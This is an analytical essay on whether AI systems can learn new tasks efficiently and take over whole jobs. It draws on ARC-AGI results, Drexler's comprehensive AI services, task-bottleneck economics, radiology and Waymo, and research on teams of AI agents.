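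Patel argues that evolution more likely gave humans a good way of learning than the equivalent of a model's pretrained knowledge, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store what a leading model keeps in terabytes of parameters. Evolution also wouldn't explain why a model that has already been trained on the internet needs hundreds of experts to teach it the next skill, when an educated adult can learn a programming language from a book.

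Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, but size alone cannot close the gap with people. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large network would need about 190 billion tokens to match the loss that Chinchilla reached with 1.4 trillion. That is about a seventh of the data (Patel estimates a tenth), but it is still hundreds of times as much text as a person encounters, so if people follow a scaling law at all, it is a different one.

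### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet also designed a test, now called ARC-AGI, on which skill gained from large amounts of training data should be of little use. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. For example, the first grid in a pair might contain several outlined shapes, and the second might contain the same shapes with every closed one filled in yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old solutions helps little.

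The puzzles are easy for people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the foundation that runs the test, says that two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles of version 1. For version 2, released in 2025, two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. Untrained people can therefore solve every puzzle, but a typical person might not solve them all.

GPT-3 scored zero on version 1 in 2020. Four years later, GPT-4o scored only 5%, despite a great deal more computation. Reasoning models then improved very quickly. They were expensive at first, but their cost fell.

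| Date | System | Version | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 1 | 88% | about $4,500 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 90.5% | $12 |
| November 2025 | Winner of the ARC Prize contest | 2 | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with software by the start-up Poetiq | 2 (public puzzles) | 75% | under $8 |

The contest figures come from ARC Prize, and the last row comes from The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). GPT-6 Astra reached 95% on version 2 in September 2026. The contest requires entries to run offline on limited hardware, yet it too was nearly solved by December, when *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a winning score of 91%.

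Most of the successful systems used a refinement loop, in which a model proposes a solution, tests it and revises it. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several copies of an open model each wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another step then compared and corrected their answers. The example pairs provide an automatic check, much as the rules do in chess. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices of design, training and inference, none of them decisive alone, which makes it hard to credit either brute force or a single great idea.

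### GPT-6 Astra and games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles of earlier versions with small turn-based games. The player receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The player must work out what the actions do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people playing for the first time, and 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

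The best model scored 0.51% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. In May GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September.

That last figure depends on the harness, the software that passes the model each new grid and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every developer, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With it, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. The other, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compresses older material when the record grows long. With the adapter, Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000, and it still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none.

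It seems fair to compare the adapter with human players, who also keep their train of thought between moves. ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups but thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, though an employer would use whichever setup worked.

The setup around a model mattered before Astra too. Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. The harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95%. That result is inflated because the team reran the games that went badly at a higher setting and kept the better score, and anyone could study the public games in advance. Even so, Sol apparently already had much of the ability, but it was badly organised.

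The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it, drawn from about 500 members of the public. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games, because it assumed a machine would have to explore more.

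Astra's notes show roughly how it played. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did, and what changes to make in what order. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has argued for explicit symbolic models for years, called this vindicating. But he thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

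ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most office work. Aguilera Briones makes a related criticism of Chollet's whole approach, arguing that a test built on one kind of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

Whether Astra counts as intelligent by Chollet's definition depends on which experience is counted. Astra learns a new game faster than most people if we count only its experience from the first move. Its efficiency is very poor if we also count pretraining, which gave it an enormous amount of experience, some of it no doubt with games and puzzles. Premise 4 requires only that the machine learn efficiently once it starts work, because pretraining is finished by then.

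### Two very small models

Some researchers instead tackled the same puzzles with hardly any computation. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025, has 7 million parameters. DeepSeek's largest V4 model has more than 200,000 times as many. The Tiny Recursive Model guesses an answer, then updates an internal scratchpad and uses it to improve the guess, up to 16 times. It scored 45% on version 1 and 8% on version 2, better than many large models of the time, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 awards.

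It simplified an earlier design, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had 27 million parameters. The earlier model has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, an arrangement its developers based on the brain. ARC Prize tested its parts in August 2025 and found that replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size made little difference, which weakened the model's apparent support for architectural insight. Repeatedly refining answers mattered much more, and most of the score came from training on the example pairs of the test puzzles.

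Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* supports that finding. He trained a small ordinary transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using about a thousand puzzles, including the test puzzles with their answers hidden. The model did about as well as the two recursive models on version 1 and scored 7% on version 2.

These systems need very little data, but they can only do ARC puzzles. So efficient learning does not guarantee breadth, nor is it required, since Astra is broad but learned inefficiently. An employer with a small, stable task and few examples might find a descendant of these models useful, but it would not help much with a job that keeps bringing new kinds of tasks.

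### Training on each task or generalising from others

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes between training a system on each task it is meant to do and training it on other tasks, then relying on it to generalise. Training on each task works well where practice is plentiful, as in Go. Ngo argues that it fails for jobs such as running a large company, which requires many skills and involves some decisions whose results take years to appear. A thousand five-year trials would take 5,000 company-years, and shareholders would not want their companies used for the early ones. Ngo therefore expects an AI chief executive to need skills learned elsewhere. He cites humans as evidence that this can work, since we run companies and do mathematics with brains that evolved before either existed.

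AI developers are trying both approaches at once by building training environments for many kinds of work. Each environment has a starting situation, a task, tools and a way to score the result. To teach financial modelling, for example, a developer might supply a company's accounts, a spreadsheet program and a list of what a good model must contain. The AI attempts the task many times from the same starting situation and improves by reinforcement learning.

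This works only if some attempts succeed. Over a thousand attempts, a model with a one-in-a-thousand success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but at one in a million the chance is 0.1%, and the model will usually learn nothing. Developers therefore first pay people to demonstrate the work. Patel describes advertisements for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

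Such waste may matter little for a skill that is used often, because a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every later use. If teaching a model one skill costs $1 million, the training costs 10 cents per use over ten million uses, but $5,000 per use if it serves one laboratory that needs the skill only 200 times. A technician would be cheaper for that laboratory. The economics therefore favour common tasks over local ones, however good the training methods are.

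Some common tasks are also hard to practise. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives this as the reason models were slow to learn to operate ordinary software, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. A thousand agents can attempt the same programming task on identical copies of a project, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising at its checkout, so developers have had to build imitations of common websites and applications. It seems that this problem can be overcome with enough effort. On a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 73% for Astra and 66% for its predecessor, with Astra taking about half the time. Nobody can build an imitation of an election or a lawsuit that is accurate enough to train on, so Ngo's problem remains for those.

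### Patel's objection and change of mind

In December 2025, Patel wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that the existence of these environments counts against the companies building them. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, he argued, there is no point in training them on Excel beforehand, since people do not practice every program they might ever use. If models will not soon learn that way, AGI is not close. By spending billions on this advance training, the companies seemed to be betting that models would not soon learn on the job.

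Patel's best example came from a dinner with a biologist, who said part of her job was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. Another guest, an AI researcher, said image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and will need something else next month, and a person can learn each new task from a few corrections.

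The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because rehearsing thousands of different tasks might teach a model how to approach unfamiliar ones, and so to learn on the job. Patel later described this as the companies' main research bet. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, had already argued in reply to an earlier essay of his that scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. Astra's success in unfamiliar games is stronger evidence for that claim than anything available in 2025, but only for tasks that fit into one session.

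Patel had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but by 13 November 2026 he expected AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind mainly because of progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Critics such as Ord replied that there was little evidence of models asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel accepted this but concluded that a model could solve a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

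Patel argues that AI research suits these models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mostly want to improve a number, such as the loss on unseen text, and often do so by combining existing ideas. Douglas told him that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier from parts then available. Patel also points to the acceleration under way at AI companies. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

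An obvious objection is that models improve through data, which a clever researcher can't just think up. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better network designs did. Patel says that most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without knowing any other field. This answers the objection for pretraining, but not obviously for the macrophages.

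The new forecast does not depend on premise 4. Patel still thinks current models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. He has changed his mind about whether such models could invent a better learner, an idea he had called "super implausible" a year earlier.

Cindy Wu, one of the readers who replied, argued that the hard part is defining a measure of general ability that a model cannot game. Patel suggested several, including how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. Astra had already beaten typical people at a simple version of that test, but Patel still could not use it as his video editor. Evidently, a model can do very well on a good measure of learning without becoming a general learner, as Wu feared.

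### Whether training in one subject helps in another

Three experiments from 2025 tested transfer. Chu and colleagues, in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained models to navigate city streets using compass directions, then tested them with instructions such as "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new instructions from 81% to 92%, while training on worked examples lowered it to 1% because those models had learned to give compass directions regardless of the instructions. This agrees with the taxi experiments, in which models learned more from practice with varied situations than from examples of perfect routes.

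In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models that had improved at mathematics and found that most had barely improved at other things. They also trained the same model on the same kind of mathematics problems in two ways. Reinforcement learning made the model better in other subjects, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at them.

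Cheng and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on six subjects in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on other subjects. They improved much less at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables unless they were trained on those tasks directly. The researchers link the difference to pretraining data, in which mathematics, programming and science are common. If they are right, training on other subjects mostly helps a model use what it learned in pretraining.

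Some transfer is plausible. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), observed that models trained on checkable problems learn to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back and forth over it. Those habits are useful for almost any task, unlike knowledge of how one firm codes its invoices.

The results of 2026 suggest that transfer is still limited. DeepSeek trained separate experts for different domains of V4 and then combined them into one model, which would be a strange way to spend money if practice in one domain were enough for the rest. The ARC-AGI scores also separate abilities that look closely related. These are from ARC Prize's *Results*:

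| Model | Date | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

Sol could infer the rule of a static puzzle almost as well as Astra but failed at games where it had to discover the rule by acting. The harness explains part of this gap, but Astra scored 63% even without its adapter. Several developers then scored above 95% within about two months of Astra. They may have found a general improvement or trained on similar games, but they have not published enough to tell which. The answer matters for premise 4 because only a general improvement would carry over to the next unfamiliar task.

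### Learning during the job

Patel has long thought that models are of limited use because they don't get better over months, as a new employee does. Patel (2025) spent over a hundred hours trying to build LLM tools for producing his podcast, and found it hard to get ordinary humanlike work out of them. A model might improve during use by keeping its experience in context, writing notes, or changing its weights.

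The easiest way to give a model experience of a new task is to put that experience in its context. Models learn efficiently from context, and they have become better at finding things in long records. On a test that hides eight items in 512,000 to a million tokens of text, Astra scored 96% and its predecessor 74%. If employees take six months to become useful, perhaps six months of experience could go into the context.

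Keeping months of experience in a model's context takes a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much as its weights hold per token of training text. Six months of work at 2,000 words an hour is about 2 million words, which would need about 640 gigabytes. Video takes about a million tokens an hour, so recording the same six months would need 320 terabytes. Newer designs need much less memory per token, but the record would still grow every day, whereas people remember what they learned and forget most of the details.

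Keeping notes takes far fewer resources. In OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes when its context fills up and search what came before. After tests that used over 20 billion tokens, Latent Space reported that Astra stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single piece of work. Frieder's system for version 3 also learned each game only through its context and files, where it recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 76% on the public leaderboard.

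Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He compares them to having each student try the saxophone once and then write advice for the next beginner. Astra's scores on version 3 offer some support. It scored 63% with only its own notes and almost 100% when its earlier reasoning was also preserved, so the notes had left out something useful. But much office knowledge, such as which client dislikes phone calls, can be written in a note without losing anything.

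Changing a model's weights would make its learning last, and this already works on a small scale. Vakde's puzzle solver learns its test puzzles this way. Patel cites Cursor, a programming tool that uses more than 400 million requests a day to teach its suggestion model which edits programmers accept. But that model learns one thing from a huge number of people, and a single firm produces too little data to train a model this way. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, no frontier model could yet learn by changing its weights while in use.

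On-policy self-distillation is one proposed remedy. For example, a model might work at a firm for a week and gather documents, mistakes and corrections in its context. A copy without that context then attempts the same work, and training moves its predictions, token by token, towards those of the experienced model. This gives far more feedback than a single reward at the end of the task, and nobody has to write an automatic check. But the copy can learn only what the experienced model learned, including its errors, so a mistaken idea about a client would become permanent too.

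Patel suggests, more speculatively, that a model could build a simulation of its workplace and practise there. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, probably beats a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, because it plays dozens of simulated games for every real step. An Atari game is small enough to simulate accurately. To practise writing payment reminders, a model would need to simulate how each client reacts to one, and learn that from the same few letters as the bookkeeper.

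## From separate tasks to whole jobs

Even if developers solve the problem of the payment reminders and then train machines on everything else a bookkeeper does, someone must still notice what needs doing next, carry information from one task to another and take responsibility for the result. Premise 5 is that machines competent at the separate tasks can also do the whole job.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

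Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), made the fullest case that many limited machines can add up to a general one. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that in practice people develop AI systems to perform tasks or provide services, such as translating documents or reading X-rays. Drexler therefore objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. If developers keep adding services, they could eventually have a collection that covers everything people do, which Drexler calls comprehensive AI services.

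The argument depends on where new services come from. In slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler describes research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". Collecting examples, training a network and testing it are tasks like any others, so AI systems can take them over one at a time. Eventually one of the services develops new services. If a customer brings an unfamiliar task, that service builds a system for it. Drexler concludes, "Automated service development is general intelligence".

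The collection as a whole can then handle unfamiliar tasks, although no single system in it needs to. A service still has to learn a new task, but it does so before starting work, whereas a bookkeeper learns on the job. In Drexler's example, self-driving vehicles can pool their experience so that a central system learns once for the whole fleet.

One objection to automating a job task by task is that the parts have to fit together. Suppose one service reads invoices, another matches them to payments and a third writes reminders. A client rings to dispute a bill, but the records have no field for disputes, so the third service sends a reminder for money the client may not owe. Every service has done its task correctly, but a bookkeeper would have remembered the call. Designers can add the missing field once they know about it, but they have to find each such gap, and the number of pairs of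 services to check grows quickly, from 45 with 10 services to 4,950 with 100.

A service that builds services also can't help until somebody has noticed and described the task. Most of the hundred small tasks Patel sees in a working day would take longer to describe than to do. Richard Ngo expects jobs such as running a company to need skills learned elsewhere. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he found Drexler's ideas important but doubted many of Drexler's conclusions.

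The third objection is that one broad model may be cheaper than many narrow ones. Translating a contract takes some knowledge of law, and answering a complaint about a boiler takes some knowledge of boilers and of how to deal with annoyed people. Separate systems would each have to learn the same language and much of the same background, which a broad model learns only once. Drexler expected a translation system to draw on wide knowledge of the world while only translating, but he also thought the pressure to perform well would make systems more focused.

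Events have supported the critics on this point. In 2026 a single model can translate, write programs and read invoices, which once required separate systems. But companies often run many copies of that model with different instructions and tools, an arrangement much like Drexler's services. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that AI agents work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool, with a defined request and response. They have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

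People may not have to design these arrangements either. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches management, says he expected organising agents to take careful human work, "akin to building a company". He now thinks models can learn to do this too, and calls it another case of the bitter lesson. If he is right, people no longer need to assemble the collection of agents, but each agent still has to be reliable enough for the others to depend on.

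### How errors compound

A machine that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a job of 20 dependent steps without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To complete 95% of such jobs without a mistake, it would have to get each step right 99.74% of the time.

This calculation assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent and that nobody catches them. The table shows how much the result depends on those assumptions, with a 5% error rate at each step.

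| What happens to mistakes | Jobs completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Independent, none caught | 36% |
| Independent, half caught and corrected | 60% |
| Independent, four-fifths caught and corrected | 82% |
| Independent, all caught, with one retry at each step | 95% |
| All concentrated in the same 5% of jobs | 95% |

A good way to check the work can therefore help more than a better model. Programmers have such checks for much of their work, but a bookkeeper who misjudges a client may not find out for months. Mistakes are also easier to manage when they are concentrated in difficult jobs rather than scattered, provided somebody can recognise those jobs in advance and give them to a person.

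### When half the work stays human

Perfect reliability at some tasks doesn't remove the others. Suppose that solicitors spend half their time drafting documents and half meeting clients, and that every case needs both in the same proportion. If a machine drafts *k* times as fast as a person, the same staff can handle more cases by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/k)

If drafting takes half the working time, a machine that drafts ten times as fast raises output 1.8-fold, and one that drafts instantly doubles it. Automating a share *s* of the work can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − s), so automating 90% allows up to a tenfold increase and automating 99% up to a hundredfold one.

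Because of this limit, solicitors still have to meet clients, but the firm may not need all its solicitors. It needs only half of them if it gets no more cases than before, but all of them if lower fees bring in twice as many. A job with a bottleneck task can therefore still need people, even if most of those who used to do it leave.

The proportions may also change as firms reorganise, although this can be slow. Inventors had developed automatic telephone switching by the early 1890s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and took about sixty years to finish. Connecting a call was a single task for the operator, but it was tied to so many other parts of the company that AT&T could not automate it without changing those too.

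### O-ring automation

In the solicitors' firm, the human half of the work stays the same after the machine arrives. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) instead study what happens if people use the time they save to do their remaining tasks better. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and to a theory of production in which one badly done task can spoil all the others.

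Gans and Goldfarb assume that output is the product of the tasks' qualities, that a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and that a machine performs a task at a given quality. In an invented example, a worker has 12 hours for three tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Without a machine, the worker spends 4 hours on each task, and output is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

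| Tasks given to the machine | Output if machine quality is 4 | Output if machine quality is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 1 | 4 × 6 × 6 = 144 | 8 × 6 × 6 = 288 |
| 2 | 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 | 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 |
| 3 | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 |

A machine of quality 4 does every task as well as the worker did, so replacing the worker entirely would gain nothing. Leaving the worker with one task triples output, because the worker can spend all 12 hours on it. To take over that last task, the machine has to do it better than the worker now does.

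In the model, automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so nobody can judge tasks one by one. In the example, automating the first task with the better machine adds 224 to output, and automating the second adds 480. Firms may also have to automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve smoothly. If each automated task cost 300, automating one would lose money, but automating both would be profitable. Workers' income can rise under partial automation because their remaining tasks become more valuable. An extra hour of work in the example adds about 17 to output before automation and 64 once the better machine has taken two tasks.

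Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indexes of jobs' exposure to AI will overstate displacement where tasks depend on each other, because the indexes simply add up the risk to each task. A post on the blog Marginal Revolution, also titled *O-Ring Automation* (2026), cites the paper as further reason to think that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse.

That goes further than the three results, which concern partial automation. The protection ends if a machine becomes good enough at the last task. It also depends on how much the work improves when the worker has more time for it. A surgeon who no longer writes up notes may operate better, but a clerk with more time to copy an address can't copy it much more accurately.

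### Uneven reliability

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the machine's quality at each task is known, but in practice an employer may not know how well an AI will do on a particular case. Econlib describes a separate model, published by Joshua Gans in January 2026, of what he calls "artificial jagged intelligence". It represents knowledge as a landscape in which the AI has some known points and is less reliable in the gaps between them. Scaling adds points, which shrinks the average gap and raises average quality. But the gaps remain uneven, and a small change in wording can move a question from near a known point to the middle of a wide gap.

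Users also encounter wide gaps more often than they would expect from the average gap, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox. Suppose a road has one gap of 1 mile between petrol stations and another of 9 miles, for an average of 5 miles. A car that breaks down at a random point will be in the 9-mile gap nine times out of ten, so the average gap around a breakdown is 8.2 miles. Doubling the number of stations could halve both averages, but the average around a breakdown would still be larger.

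An employer can't tell from a benchmark score whether an AI will get a particular clause in a contract right. In Econlib's example, a legal assistant comes to trust an AI that handles 95% of contract reviews brilliantly, then fails to notice when it makes a confident mistake in a routine clause. Firms will therefore need people to check the AI's work and test the AI in their own field, and Econlib infers that AI will not end human jobs.

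The need for checking is a good reason to expect a new bottleneck, but the number of people it will occupy depends on how easily mistakes can be found. If a firm can identify the risky clauses, one lawyer might check the work of fifty machines. If the mistakes look like correct answers, somebody has to read everything, and the machine saves much less labor. Another model could do some of the checking, but one built in the same way may miss the same mistakes.

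### Restrepo's bottleneck and supplementary work

Human bottlenecks matter less if machines can eventually do every task. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that a finite amount of computation can do any kind of work and that the supply of computation grows without limit, then works out the long-run consequences. Restrepo calls the first assumption AGI, but it doesn't restrict how the machines are built, so Drexler's services would satisfy it just as well as a single general machine. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise this economic definition because it makes a rigorous argument possible.

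Restrepo divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Output can't keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work grows too, or its value rises without limit. His examples are growing food, producing energy and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without that work becoming extremely expensive. Restrepo suggests that this might include the arts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

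In this model, machines eventually take part in every bottleneck task. The supply of human work is limited, so a bottleneck task done only by people would hold back everything else as computation grew, and firms would put computation into that task as well. Comparative advantage, the principle that both sides gain if each does what it is relatively best at, therefore doesn't reserve any bottleneck task for people alone. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because wages are too low to justify using a machine.

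Wages then depend on how much computation a person saves:

highest wage = value of a unit of computation × computation needed to replace the worker

If the computation to replace an accountant costs $20 an hour, nobody will pay the accountant more than that. In the long run the value of a unit of computation settles at a constant level, so wages stop growing while output grows with the number of chips. Labour's share of income can't exceed

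human work / (human work + machine computation)

with the human work measured by the computation needed to replace it. When the two are equal, labour can receive at most half of all income. When machines have 99 times as much, it can receive at most 1%. If computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, the economy would go from the first situation to the second in less than four years.

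It is hard to say when that period might begin. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. The figure for computers is out of date, since the Colossus 2 data centre alone exceeds it. Even so, eight billion brains at the lower estimate would have about 50,000 times the capacity of Colossus 2. Machines may need much less computation than a brain for many tasks, or much more for a few, and the model does not determine which.

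Restrepo disagrees with Gans and Goldfarb less than their conclusions suggest. In one version of Restrepo's transition, computation is plentiful, but each task can be automated only after someone invents a way to do it. Workers with the last unautomated skill can earn a large premium, as in the O-ring model. When a machine can do their last task, their pay suddenly drops to the cost of the computation that replaces them. In the other version, the methods exist but computation is scarce, so automation is gradual and wages change smoothly.

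Restrepo disagrees more sharply with Korinek and Suh, in whose simulations wages can collapse. He finds that total wages end up no lower than before AGI. If they were lower, he argues, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He accepts that this reasoning fails if the workers also need other scarce resources, because they would have to compete with the AI economy for them. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, workers need capital, which owners can use for machines instead. In reality people also need land and energy, so Restrepo's conclusion about wages is weaker than his result about labour's share.

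### Why driving is easier to replace than radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The following year, researchers at Stanford reported that a network called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. US regulators have since authorised about a thousand AI devices for radiology. Yet in 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts, and radiologists earned an average of about $520,000, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress.

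Bottlenecks explain part of this. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If a machine did all the interpretation instantly, each radiologist could handle at most 1/0.64, or 1.56, times as much work. A 56% increase in demand would be enough to keep every radiologist employed, and doctors tend to order more scans when imaging is faster and cheaper.

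The machines also did only part of the interpretation. A typical device checks for one or a few abnormalities on one kind of scan, and many do worse at hospitals whose patients and equipment differ from those in their training data. A radiologist must still examine the image for everything else. AI saves more work where a hospital can safely skip a human reading. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women, AI sorted the scans by risk so that most needed one radiologist instead of the usual two. This cut the reading work by 44%, and the screening found more cancers.

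Driving has gone differently. Waymo, a sister company of Google, reported in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas, according to the company's analysis. Waymo's system can't do a bookkeeper's job or read an X-ray, but it replaces the driver on those rides.

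Waymo limits where its cars drive, but within that area the system handles all of the driving, including every junction, cyclist and ambulance, so the car doesn't need a human driver. Most radiology devices instead check each patient for a single finding. A few follow Waymo's approach and handle some patients' scans entirely. ChestLink, which European regulators approved in 2022, reports on chest X-rays it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists.

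A taxi driver's job also includes fewer tasks besides driving. Apps had already taken over payment and finding passengers, and passengers can load their own luggage. The remaining human work need not grow in proportion to the number of rides. Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The assistants respond when a car requests help with a confusing situation, but they do not steer it.

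This arrangement works as long as the cars don't all need help at once. Because they share the same human helpers, a surge in requests can stop the whole service, even if the cars rarely need help on an ordinary day. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for a person to confirm, and there were so many requests that the resulting delays left cars blocking streets.

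Waymo is not purely narrow AI either, since the company has said it uses a model trained from Google's broad Gemini model to help interpret rare scenes, such as a vehicle on fire. Waymo is also still far from replacing drivers in general. Google began the project in 2009, and its 400,000 rides a week come to about 57,000 a day. Uber's customers took about 38 million trips a day, including deliveries, in the third quarter of 2025.

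### Whether a million agents are cleverer than one

Novelist and futurist Ramez Naam argues against relying on a very large team of copies to do a difficult job that one model can't. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) accepts that adding agents solves more problems in less time, but finds that it does much less to help a system solve harder problems. The gains often diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless somebody finds much better ways to divide the work. In an earlier essay, Naam pointed out that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold.

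Toby Ord's figures support a similar conclusion. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord found a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each agent on the team used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents was worth giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. If that rate continued to a million agents, which is far beyond the evidence, they would be worth giving a single agent 3⁶ to 5⁶ times as many tokens, or about 700 to 16,000 times. Ord had hoped for a lower figure, which would have made runaway progress in AI research less likely.

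The best evidence against Naam appeared a month before his essay. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared directory to exchange findings, without assigning them roles. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, *k* communicating agents solved as many tasks as about 4*k* agents working separately, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Teams could reliably solve a task that no agent managed alone. In another test, four communicating agents compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes. The best person had managed 2,461 bytes, and the best of four separate agents managed 3,160.

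These results show that a team can do more than go faster. They don't contradict Ord, who compared teams with one agent working for longer, whereas Park and colleagues compared them with separate attempts. Separate agents could still do better than a team when computation was limited or there was no clear measure of progress, and many office tasks have no such measure. A better model can also matter far more than a larger team. The largest team in the ARC-AGI-3 experiment, 33 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 8% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra alone later scored nearly 100% on the benchmark's own scale. The economist Noah Smith, introducing Naam's essay, likewise questions how much the limits of teams matter while the underlying models keep improving.

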